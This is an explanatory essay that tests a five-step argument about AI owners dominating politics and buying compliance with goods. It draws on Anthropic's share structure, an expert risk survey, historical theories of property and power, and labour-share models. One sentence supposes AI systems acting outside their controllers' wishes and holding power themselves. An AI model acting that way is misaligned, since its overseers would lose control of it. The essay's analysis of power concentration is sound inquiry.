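# Whether the owners of frontier AI could dominate economic and political life and secure compliance by providing goods

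## The claim and the terms it uses

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much or most of the work people are now paid to do. If it does, the people who own or run the AI could become very rich while many others lose their main source of income. One worry is that those who own or run it would dominate economic and political life, and would keep the rest of the public compliant by supplying food, money and other goods.

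A version of the first half appears in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a briefing from an organisation that gives career advice. On this account AI could displace workers and leave most people with much less economic and political power, while a tiny number of people end up in charge of the systems, whether by seizing institutions, by outspending them or by confusing the public. The second half, about goods, is a separate idea. Put together, the two make a chain of five links:

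1. AI replaces labour. Firms and governments use AI systems for work that they now pay people to do.
2. Income moves to owners. Less of what the economy produces goes to wages, and more goes to whoever owns the AI and the equipment behind it.
3. Economic power becomes political power. The people with the money, or with the AI, get their way on laws and public decisions.
4. Owners supply goods. They give the public enough to live on, or more.
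5. People comply. They do not resist the arrangement, and the goods are a large part of the reason.

Each link can fail on its own. AI might do a great deal of work while people find other work that pays. Wages might fall, but the gains might go mostly to customers through lower prices, or to landlords and power companies, rather than to AI firms. A government might tax and regulate the rich owners. The owners might hold power and give nothing away, which is the fear behind the "intelligence curse", an analogy with oil states that neglect their people. People might accept food and money from the owners and still vote against them or riot.

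The full claim needs all five links, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each link had, for illustration, a 70% chance of holding given the links before it, all five would hold about one time in six. If the chain broke because owners dominated but supplied nothing, people would be worse off than if all five links held.

### Owners and controllers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the firms that build them. Owners are people or bodies with a claim on the profits of those firms, or on the profits from the chips, data centres and energy that the systems need. Controllers are the people who decide what an AI firm or its systems do, and they may own little of the firm. People who talk about "the owners of AI" usually don't distinguish owners from controllers, although the two groups differ a good deal at some firms.

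For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported selling a total of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, roughly 8% of the shares outstanding. The buyers got a claim on profits but almost no say in the company's decisions. Holders of these Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote, according to the filing quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

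Amazon and Google own far more but have no ordinary vote. At the time of the sale, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). They have other ways to apply pressure. Anthropic rents computing from both, and has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, however much it uses. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first. So an owner without a vote can still have bargaining power, which is what a group can gain by threatening to withhold something others need or to make them worse off.

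Anthropic's seven co-founders hold most of the votes. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders organised holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The founders also own ordinary shares, about 12.6% of the equity by the count in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, but this would not weaken their control of the firm. Lichtenberg points out that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. The special share lapses only when the number of founders remaining in their company has been below three for 90 days.

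However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with five seats for trustees, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors also have a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. It is debatable how much independent control this gives the trust. After a close reading of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. On his reading, seven people who together own about an eighth of the company control it for now.

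The US government holds a different part of control. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the firm refused to let its products serve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by a vote of 2-1 according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for the firm's views. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. So far, the government has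 shown that it can make a refusal very expensive, which gives it a good deal of power over a firm, but less than the power to give the firm orders.

Anthropic calls its structure novel, so other AI firms will not match it in detail, but the gap between owning and controlling a company is common. According to a count Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Companies usually do this to leave most of the votes with a small group. In the chain of five links, the second is about owners, because it concerns who receives the income, but the third is at least as much about controllers. Evidence that AI profits flow to Amazon's shareholders, for example, would not show who decides what the AI does.

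### Power over people and power to get things done

Dominating political life means having power over people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, or to settle matters that affect them without their say. 80,000 Hours distinguishes this from the power to earn money and "get stuff done". A laboratory that designs a drug, or a company that builds a railway in half the usual time, has a lot of the power to get things done but may have little power over people.

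Until now large undertakings have needed the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Their leaders have to pay, persuade or compel these people, and some can refuse. With a large enough AI workforce, a small group could do things on that scale with hardly anyone else's agreement. This would immediately increase what the group can get done. It is less clear that it would also increase the group's power over everybody else, which the third link in the argument has to establish. 80,000 Hours allows that existing laws and institutions might keep that power within limits.

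The sociologist Michael Mann divided power over people into four kinds by its source, which helps show what the third link involves. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and which norms they accept. Economic power comes from control over the making and exchange of goods. Military power is organised force. Political power belongs to the state, which makes rules for a territory and enforces them. People can often use one kind of power to gain another, as a rich donor does by funding a candidate, but the four do not always go together. A senior police official, for example, may have a great deal of political power and a modest salary.

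The AI owner in the claim starts with only economic power, which is less secure than it looks because property depends on other sources of power. A firm that owned every data centre in a country would still rely on courts and police to keep other people out of them, unless it had force of its own. The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon is consistent with this. The firm had a product that the military wanted to use on the military's terms, and the department had a large budget and a procurement statute. An owner who wanted to dominate would have to win over the state, capture it or manage without it, and each would take more than money.

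### Provision and compliance

Provision is the supply of food, goods, services or money to people who do not earn them by working. It ranges from a free meal to a universal basic income, which is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. An owner may provide directly, or a state may tax owners and pass the money on. The public may receive just as much either way, but an owner can personally decide to stop only when providing directly.

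Compliance means not resisting those in power, whatever the reason. People may comply for at least four reasons. They may approve of the arrangement, or think it good enough. They may fear punishment. They may depend on those in power for something they cannot get elsewhere. Or they may be unable to resist because they have nothing to withhold, no way to organise and no effective weapons. One person can have several of these reasons at once.

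Goods can secure only some kinds of compliance. They can win approval, at least for a while. They can create dependence if the giver can cut them off and nobody else offers the same. They do much less to produce fear, so owners who rely on fear have to spend on police, informers or armed machines instead. If people cannot resist at all, owners don't need goods to keep order, which removes the most obvious motive for the fourth link. Owners would then provide for the public only out of kindness or for some other reason.

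The fifth link is hard to test because a quiet population looks much the same under all four motives until something changes. If people comply because they approve, a cut in supplies should bring complaints and perhaps protest. If they comply because they depend on the supplies, the threat of a cut should make them more obedient, but an actual cut might make them less so, since they would then have less to lose. If they comply out of fear, the test is how they behave when the police leave. People who cannot resist will stay quiet whatever happens to the supplies, so their quiet is not evidence that the goods secured their compliance.

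All five links also depend on the AI doing what its controllers want. If it does not, the controllers may have no more say than anyone else, and the question becomes what the AI systems do with their power.

### How experts rate the danger

In 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, including concentrated power, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, then see one another's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds, from September to November, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they rated, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations carry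 on as they are and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

"Power centralization" ranked fourth for severity, with a mean expert rating of 3.47 out of 5. It was defined for the experts as an AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to or ownership of powerful AI, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. The three risks ranked above it (dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. On average, the experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changes (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and an 11% chance with precautions. One panellist thought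 the risk was unusually hard to reduce because the organisations developing AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits.

The 18% is easy to misread because an outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is low for this industry, since Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone was worth about $161 billion at the offer price. An expert who expected a large economic loss could have given the same answer as one who expected a worldwide dictatorship. The definition also joins concentrated power to unequal benefits, and a person could rate it as severe while believing only the second link of the chain. No question dealt with provision or compliance.

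The estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that specialists in a field often give extreme outcomes a higher probability than skilled forecasters do. They list power centralization among the risks on which the panel disagreed more, since it has no historical base rate.

Every expert on the panel, whatever their field, was asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization ranked second, picked by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

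## Earlier theories of how owning productive assets gives power over people

The idea that people must obey whoever feeds them is much older than AI. Writers since the seventeenth century have used it to explain why kings lost power to landowners, why peasants became serfs and why factory workers put up with bad terms. Nearly all of them assumed that owners need other people to plough, fight or run the machines. The claim about AI does not depend on this assumption. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) describes AI development as a bet that human labour will lose value. If it does, some parts of the older theories will no longer apply, and others will apply better than before.

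### Landowners and the people they fed

In *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), the English political writer James Harrington argued that political power follows the ownership of land. He reasoned that a person without bread becomes the servant of whoever feeds him, and "if a man thus feeds a whole people, they are under his empire". If one man owns about three quarters of the land, the country is an absolute monarchy. If the nobility own that much, the king has to share power with them. If ownership is spread so widely that no small group outweighs the rest, the country is a commonwealth.

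Thomas Hobbes held that government rests on armed force. Harrington replied that an army "is a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed", so it obeys whoever owns the land that feeds it. He argued that a government falls when the balance of land ownership shifts, and he thought the English monarchy began to weaken after a law let the nobility sell their estates. To keep the balance stable, he proposed capping landholdings, at a revenue of £2,000 a year according to the website The Diary of Samuel Pepys. Except in trading cities with little land, such as Genoa, he thought money was a weaker basis for power than land because it has no roots.

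An army of machines doesn't need food, but it does need electricity, chips and repairs, so Harrington's argument also applies to whoever owns the means to supply them. The argument gives that owner no reason to feed the public, because the public are no longer the army. Harrington also allowed that force could change who owns property to suit the government, as it would if a state seized the data centres.

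In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, Book III, Chapter 4), Adam Smith explains how landowners gained power over people by feeding them. In a country with no foreign trade or fine manufactures, a great landowner has far more food than his household can eat and nothing to exchange it for. He can use the surplus only to feed other people, perhaps a thousand of them. These retainers give him nothing of equal value in return, so they have to obey him, much as soldiers have to obey a prince who pays them.

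In parts of the Scottish Highlands, a family could rent enough land to live on for a few shillings or a sheep a year, far less than the land was worth to them, and the landlord could end the arrangement whenever he liked. Smith thought this made the tenant as dependent as a servant, since the landlord was in effect feeding him in his own home. A tenant who paid the full value of the land was less dependent, even if he too could be told to leave. He and the landlord gained about equally from each other, and he would not risk his life or fortune in the landlord's service. The dependence therefore came from the low rent as well as from the landlord's right to end the arrangement.

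In Adam Smith's account, control of food gave the landowner political power. He could turn all his people against any one of them who broke the peace, which made him their judge, and he led them in war. A king who tried to collect a small debt on such an estate would have needed almost as much effort as putting down a civil war. Smith's best example is Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland gentleman whose rents never exceeded £500 a year. Lochiel tried his own people for the most serious crimes without any legal warrant, and in 1745 he took 800 of them into rebellion with him. Smith's evidence is mostly a few such anecdotes, and he admits that one of them, about an earl who fed 30,000 people a day, may be exaggerated. The cases also come from places where the state was weak. They show that control of food can produce courts and soldiers where there is little else to provide them, but they don't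 show that it would prevail against a modern police force.

Smith thought that lords lost their power once trade gave them luxuries to buy, because they preferred spending on themselves to feeding other people. In his example, a lord would give up the price of keeping a thousand men for a year, and the authority that went with it, for a pair of diamond buckles. A man with £10,000 a year had once kept perhaps a thousand families, all at his command. By Smith's time, a man with the same income directly kept fewer than twenty people and could command about ten footmen.

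His spending might still support as many people as before, because the price of the buckles paid the wages of everyone who had helped to make them. But he now provided only a hundredth or a thousandth of each person's living, and a tradesman with a thousand customers is a little obliged to all of them but doesn't depend on any one of them. His money therefore bought almost none of the obedience it had bought when he provided people's entire living.

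The lords then dismissed their retainers and cleared what Smith calls the "unnecessary mouths" from their land, as Highland landlords later did on a large scale in the Clearances. The lords wanted higher rents from the remaining farmers, who would agree only in return for long leases. Landlords could no longer evict these tenants at will, so the tenants became independent as well.

This supports the idea that goods can secure compliance, but only under certain conditions. An AI owner who supplied a family's whole living and could stop at any time would have roughly the power the Highland landlord had. If the owner supplied only a small part of that living, alongside a government and several other firms, the owner would have about as much power over the family as one customer has over a shop.

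Smith's account gives much less reason to expect that owners would supply anything. His feudal lords fed retainers when they had no other use for their surplus food, and stopped when they could exchange it for luxuries such as diamond buckles. AI owners already have plenty of other things to spend on. The retainers are the closest example in these theories to people whose labour nobody needs, because the lords did not keep them to work the land. But retainers could fight, so a lord who stopped feeding them lost a private army. An owner with armed machines would not lose an army by cutting people off. Smith's tradesman was independent of any one lord because a thousand customers wanted his work, but the people an AI owner stopped supplying would have no such customers if machines made the goods.

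### Workers who own nothing but their labour

By the nineteenth century, factories had joined land as the most important kinds of property. Karl Marx, in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), described the wage worker as free in two senses. He may sell his labour to anyone, and he is "free" of any land, tools or materials with which he could support himself. No particular employer can compel him, but he has to work for one of them. In Marx's account, the employer pays him roughly what it costs to live and keeps the rest of the value he produces. Machinery gives the employer more power, because the people it puts out of work compete for the remaining jobs and hold wages down.

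Marx expected workers to end capitalism themselves, since it gathers them together and cannot run without them. If owners stop needing workers, workers can no longer end it this way. Much of Marx's theory would also stop applying, because it holds that profit comes from labour and that the unemployed matter to owners mainly as a threat to people with jobs. In a fully automated economy, owners would have no workers to exploit and could exclude everyone else from the economy.

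In *The Servile State*, the English writer Hilaire Belloc (1912) agreed with much of this diagnosis but expected a different outcome. He thought most English workers feared dismissal more than the courts, because the owners of land and capital could grant or refuse them a livelihood. He also thought the arrangement was unstable, because an employer buys a worker's productive hours and has no direct reason to pay for his childhood, illness or old age. If every employer acted on this, so many people would starve that employers would run out of workers. England had therefore been keeping people alive by other means, such as the Poor Laws, since the time of Elizabeth I.

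Belloc saw three stable alternatives to capitalism. The state could own the land and capital, most families could own some of it, or the law could compel people without property to work for those who had it, in return for a guaranteed living. He called the last of these the servile state and thought it the most likely, because owners would keep their property and workers would gain security. The forecast has done badly, since Britain went on to build pensions and social insurance without creating a permanent class legally compelled to work for owners. Socialists had a different objection. In the World Socialist Movement's *Socialism versus the Servile State*, a critic replied that workers were already slaves, and that slavery under modern conditions has to take the form of competition and insecurity.

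The servile state looks a lot like the fourth and fifth links of the chain, since people receive goods and submit, but the owners get work in return. People who lived on an income from AI owners would not be slaves by Belloc's definition, since no law would compel them to work. They would get the security without giving anything for it, and the owners would no longer have to worry about running out of workers. Belloc wanted to spread property widely, but he saw that the new owners could sell to the old ones, and soon a few people would own everything again. Any plan to give the public shares in AI firms would face the same difficulty.

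Robert Hale's *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) traced owners' power to property law. When the state protects property, it forces everyone except the owner to keep off it, and the owner can charge for permission to use it. A man with no money may not eat existing food, grow his own, or use machines to make things to sell, because other people own the food, the land and the machines. So he works for an owner. The power any one employer has over him depends on how hard it would be for him to find another.

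Workers and customers can also make threats, since they can withhold their labour or their money. Hale concluded that "income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons". In his account, employers have to pay workers enough to keep them fit for work, much as they feed their horses. They pay more than this only out of generosity or fear that the workers will leave.

If owners don't need labour, they have no reason to pay either part of the wage. They don't need to keep people fit for work, and they don't fear losing workers they don't want. People who lived on wages also have no money to withhold as customers. The law still keeps them from taking other people's food or using their land, so owners keep their bargaining power while everyone else loses most of theirs. However, in Hale's account the owners' power comes from the state, so the state can distribute it differently, for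 example by taxing owners and paying people whose bargaining power is weak. This remedy lasts only as long as owners need the state to guard their property.

Libertarians dispute Hale's use of the word "coercion". A reply published by the Mises Institute argues that a government can have people beaten into submission and that a private business deal is nothing like this. This is a reasonable point about the word, since a shopkeeper who refuses to sell you bread cannot also put you in prison, but the man in Hale's example still has nothing he may lawfully eat.

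### One controller or many

The economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that control of the means of production could give power over people, and used this as an argument for private property. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he wrote that people can decide what to do with themselves only because control of the means of production "is divided among many people acting independently". If a single body held all of it, whether a dictator or "society" as a whole, it would have complete power over everyone. Wikipedia's article on the book quotes a saying he repeats with approval, that "opposition means death by slow starvation" where the state is the only employer.

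Hayek's remarks also suggest a reply to Belloc and Hale. On this view, competition keeps any single owner from having much power over you, because if one refuses you, you can go to another.

In later work Hayek named some exceptions. The article *Hayek's Conception of Freedom* quotes his example of a spring in an oasis. People settle there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, but a second spring dries up and they must do whatever the owner of the first one demands. Hayek counted this as coercion because the owner can withhold something indispensable. He thought such cases were rare. According to another critic at the Mises Institute, he also conceded that an employer's threat of dismissal, which he did not normally call coercive, could be coercive in a mining town or during acute unemployment. The critic objected that the miners had moved there freely and could leave, and that the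 employer had not caused the unemployment.

If AI replaces most labour, acute unemployment will no longer be an exception, and competition between owners would do little to correct it. Ten employers protect a worker better than one because they bid against each other to hire him. If none of them has any use for him, all ten can refuse him. Several rival AI firms would therefore give the public much less protection than several rival employers do now, unless people still had something else the firms wanted, such as votes or money from another source. Hayek's principle would still apply to ownership itself, because dividing control of the AI would help people if most of them owned a share.

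### Why owners coerce the workers they need

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published in a journal in 1970), the economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why landowners have sometimes enslaved workers and sometimes hired them. He argued that owners gain most from compulsion when labour is scarce. If good land is free to anyone, a peasant can always farm for himself, so a landlord has to pay him about as much as he could make alone. This leaves the landlord with no income unless the government stops peasants from leaving. Any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can therefore exist together, but not all three.

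Russia was Domar's main case. Its peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. In between, the state fought long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them estates, while new conquests along the Volga drew peasants away from the centre. Landowners competed for the peasants who remained, and the government stopped this competition by abolishing the peasants' right to move.

Domar also worked out when an owner would let slaves go. A free worker usually produces more than a slave but costs more to pay. The owner will free the slave only if the extra output is greater than the extra cost. In Domar's notation,

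*P*<sub>f</sub> − *P*<sub>s</sub> > *W*<sub>f</sub> − *W*<sub>s</sub>

where *P* is what each produces, *W* is what each costs, and the letters f and s stand for free and slave. Suppose, for illustration, that a free worker produces 120 and earns 70, while a slave produces 100 and costs 40 to keep. Freedom adds 20 to output and 30 to costs, so the owner keeps the slave. If a growing population pushes the free wage down to 45, freedom adds only 5 to costs, and the owner does better by hiring. When labour is plentiful enough, owning people becomes pointless and they go free, "provided they stay poor".

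Domar's calculation can be extended to machines. If a machine does the same work for less than it costs to feed a person, the owner loses money on both slaves and hired workers. He then has no reason to force anyone to work and no economic reason to feed them. This would rule out a return to serfdom, and the public would be free in Domar's sense but have no wages.

History only partly fits Domar's theory. Western European serfdom was declining by 1300, when the population had grown and many people were looking for land, as he would expect. But the Black Death then made labour scarce again, and serfdom did not return in England. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value here and suggested a political explanation, that the landowners were too divided to get the laws they wanted. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* sets out the opposite theory, in which scarcity helped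 peasants because empty farms gave them somewhere else to go. In a study of Bohemia, Klein and Ogilvie found that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom, though politics and other factors could also matter.

So scarce labour can lead to serfdom or slavery, or to better terms for workers, depending on who controls the government. Domar also argued that owners lose interest in holding on to workers who are easy to replace. That half of his theory matters more for the question about AI, and the Black Death is not evidence against it.

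### What the theories have in common

In all of these accounts, owners have the most power when there are few of them and people have no other supplier and cannot provide for themselves. Together these conditions allow an owner to make people dependent, but they do not give him a reason to supply anything. In the older cases, he usually supplied people because he wanted them to work or fight for him.

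The number of owners matters most clearly in Harrington's and Hayek's theories. Harrington's threshold was about three quarters of the land, and no AI owner holds close to that share of a country's property. But Hale's penniless man would go hungry even if there were thousands of owners acting independently, as long as he was not one of them. When labour has no value, the number of people who own nothing is probably a better measure of the danger than the number of firms.

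A second supplier weakens the threat to cut people off, as a second spring would have in Hayek's oasis. Today the obvious second supplier is the state, which pays pensions and benefits regardless of whether a particular company approves of the recipients. An owner who wanted to control people by providing for them would have to take over those payments or make the government depend on him for the money.

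Being able to provide for themselves has long protected people from depending on owners. Domar's landlords needed a law to keep peasants from leaving because the peasants could support themselves elsewhere, and Belloc wanted families to own land and tools so that they could do the same. Cheap AI might make this easier if a household could run machines that grew its food or repaired its house, but the household would still need secure possession of land, energy and materials. Smith's Highland tenants grew their own food and were still as dependent as servants, because the landlord could evict them at will. A family would be in much the same position if a company could stop its machines by cancelling a licence.

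## How AI could move income from workers to owners, and to which owners

How much income AI would take from workers depends mainly on how easily firms can use it in their place. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make with given amounts of capital and labour. Capital here means machines, buildings, software and chips. In one common version,

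*Y* = [*aK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* is the weight on capital. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms swap workers for capital when capital becomes cheaper. This version keeps σ constant however much capital there is. If firms compete for workers, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. The labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work, is then

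(1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup> / [*aK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]

With the amount of labour fixed, more capital lowers this share if σ is above 1 and raises it if σ is below 1.

Suppose σ is 2, the weight on capital is 0.4, and there is one unit of labour. With one unit of capital, output is 1 and workers get 60% of it. Now let capital grow to 100 units. Since ρ is one half, *K*<sup>ρ</sup> is the square root of 100, and the labour share falls to 0.6/(4 + 0.6), or about 13%. But output grows to 4.6 squared, or about 21, so the wage rises 4.6-fold, from 0.6 to about 2.8, while owners' income rises 46-fold, from 0.4 to about 18.4.

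The same hundredfold increase in capital has very different effects at other elasticities:

| Elasticity (σ) | Labour share afterwards | Wage, as a multiple of the old one | Total income from capital, as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 13% | 4.6 | 46 |

The wage rises in all three cases, so a falling labour share need not make workers poorer. With an elasticity of 2, workers could buy 4.6 times as much as before and would not need anyone to provide for them, although owners would have far more to spend on politics. The claim that owners keep the public quiet with goods therefore holds only if workers fare worse than this.

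An elasticity of 2 is also well above what economists have usually measured. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They use this finding to dispute the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich tend to pull ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. When capital needs workers, adding more of it makes each machine less valuable and each worker more valuable. They give the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them.

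AI might raise the elasticity. In the extreme case, it would do exactly the same work as a person, without needing a person alongside it. As σ grows without limit, the formula becomes *aK* + (1 − *a*)*L*. In the example with 100 units of capital, output is then 40.6 and the labour share is 1.5%. The wage is still 0.6, because extra machines no longer make a worker more useful.

Wages could also fall. If an AI system can do an hour of a translator's work for $3, nobody who cares only about the result will pay a translator more than $3 an hour. If the cost of running the AI drops to 30 cents, so does the most a translator can charge, unless the AI firm has little competition. In that case the firm can charge more than its running cost, and its price is the limit on the wage. Whether the translator ends up poorer depends on how far other prices fall, and some, such as rent, may not fall at all.

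Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model how AI affects the pay of three groups of workers: people AI can replace, such as routine coders and translators; people who build AI; and people in neither group, such as nurses. In the model, as AI improves, the pay of people it can replace falls, even though total output grows. They mostly keep working, often at other tasks. Nurses' pay grows in line with output, and AI engineers' pay grows faster.

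In Jackson and Kanik's model, an AI monopolist charges more than competing AI firms would, so businesses adopt AI more slowly and the pay of replaceable workers falls less. Total output is also lower. Price competition between AI firms would therefore limit their owners' profits but make things worse for anyone whose job the AI can do. However, the model assumes that AI is made entirely by labour, so under competition all income still goes to workers of some kind, and some of what translators lose goes to engineers. For owners to dominate such an economy, capital would have to replace the engineers as well.

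### If AI could do all the work

Trammell and Patel consider what happens once robots and computers can do everything, including making more robots and computers. Labour then no longer limits what the economy can produce. Capital can accumulate without losing much of its value, and its share of income rises towards 100%. Historically, that share has ranged between 20% and 40% in developed countries.

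AI would also let money buy talent more reliably. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX still got far ahead. Talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and some won't work for whoever offers the most. With AI, anyone with enough chips could run as many copies of an AI engineer as they liked. This would help people who are already rich, and it would take away the advantage in talent that has been the main way for people without money to overtake them.

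If nearly all income came from capital, the distribution of income would follow the distribution of wealth, which is far more unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the shift to capital income would therefore raise the income figure to about 0.75. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

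They expect the coefficient to rise further because the assets that would gain most have the fewest owners. For shares in listed companies it is above 0.9, and 42% of Americans held none in 2022. Rich people also tend to save more and get better returns, and under full automation rising wages would no longer offset this.

Some models assume that AI income follows wealth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives each household a share of all automated labour in proportion to its wealth raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, a household with ten times the wealth gets ten times the AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets a hundred times as much. Because this rule is an assumption, the model is not evidence that income would be divided this way, but it does show how people would behave if they expected it. They would all try to save more to get a bigger share,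 nobody would get ahead, and one-year interest rates would reach 10–16% rather than about 3%.

People who doubt that workers would lose nearly everything usually argue that some work will always need a person, that new jobs will appear, or that ordinary people already own enough capital to share in the gains.

Trammell gives the best version of the argument about human work himself, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Part of what people pay for at a concert is that humans are playing, and a perfect robot band doesn't supply that. Even a mild taste for such things could keep the labour share high. In his example, the satisfaction a person gets is

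*u* = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>)

where *K* is now the quantity of things machines provide and *L* the quantity people provide. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so this person does not care very much about the human touch. But people buy each thing up to the point where its price matches what a little more of it is worth to them, and the value of a little more machine output falls very fast. With *L* fixed at 1, the formula implies that labour receives about 9% of spending when *K* is 1, about half when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10. Once everybody has a warehouse full of machine-made goods, one more concert ticket is worth more to them than a second warehouse.

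Trammell doubts that this will happen. Many other things will stay scarce too, such as beaches, historical artefacts and anything under patent. Governments and companies could keep spending without limit on weapons, lawyers and advertising, because each wants more than its rivals have. Time is also limited, so people who spend an evening at a concert give up whatever machines could offer them that evening. Some passengers already prefer driverless taxis, and would still choose them if human drivers worked for free.

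Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6% of US output. Demand for human teachers, carers and priests could make the total much larger, but the best-known performers might take a large part of it. If labour's share of income were 30% but went mostly to celebrities, most people would be about as dependent as if it were zero.

Trammell thinks wages could rise even while the labour share collapses. Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone, although the rest of the world earns far more in total. Similarly, people could specialise in the work where machines have the smallest advantage. This is compatible with the limit on wages described above. While chips are scarce, running an AI on one job means not running it on another, so AI labour is expensive and the limit is high. The limit falls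 as chips become plentiful, and Trammell accepts that wages could fall to zero.

The argument from new jobs has historical support. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) reviews the evidence on industrial robots and cites a study of local US labour markets in which robots reduced both employment and wages. In Germany, however, new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots, and in Japan cheaper robots increased output so much that employment rose.

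These robots could weld and lift but couldn't do the new service jobs. The argument works only if new jobs keep appearing that AI can't do as cheaply. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models two cases. In the first, AI remains a tool that needs people to use it, so its share of income shrinks towards zero as it becomes abundant, and human thinking keeps a stable share. In the second, AI can perform every essential task alone, and the human share disappears. Nobody has measured which case we are heading for, and the evidence on robots isn't enough to determine it.

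The argument from wide ownership starts from the fact that most families in rich countries own something, usually a home or a pension. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think homes will do badly as investments, because an ordinary house plays no part in producing chips, robots or energy. Most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The land itself adds little, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If people no longer need to live near jobs, the value of a house's location could shrink.

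Pensions are more promising because pension funds hold shares in large companies. But the fraction of US corporate capital held by private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and ordinary savers can rarely invest in these firms. AI start-ups are a prominent example, and much of their growth may be over by the time they sell shares to the public.

Owners also have to keep adding to their holdings to gain much. In the example with an elasticity of 2, total income from capital rose 46-fold, but the amount of capital rose 100-fold, so the income from each unit fell by more than half. A saver who reinvested enough to keep a constant share of all capital would receive 46 times as much income. Someone who had to live on the income and never added to the original holding would receive less than half as much as before. Unless taxes or public funds spread the gains, wide ownership at the start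 would probably most help people who can afford to reinvest.

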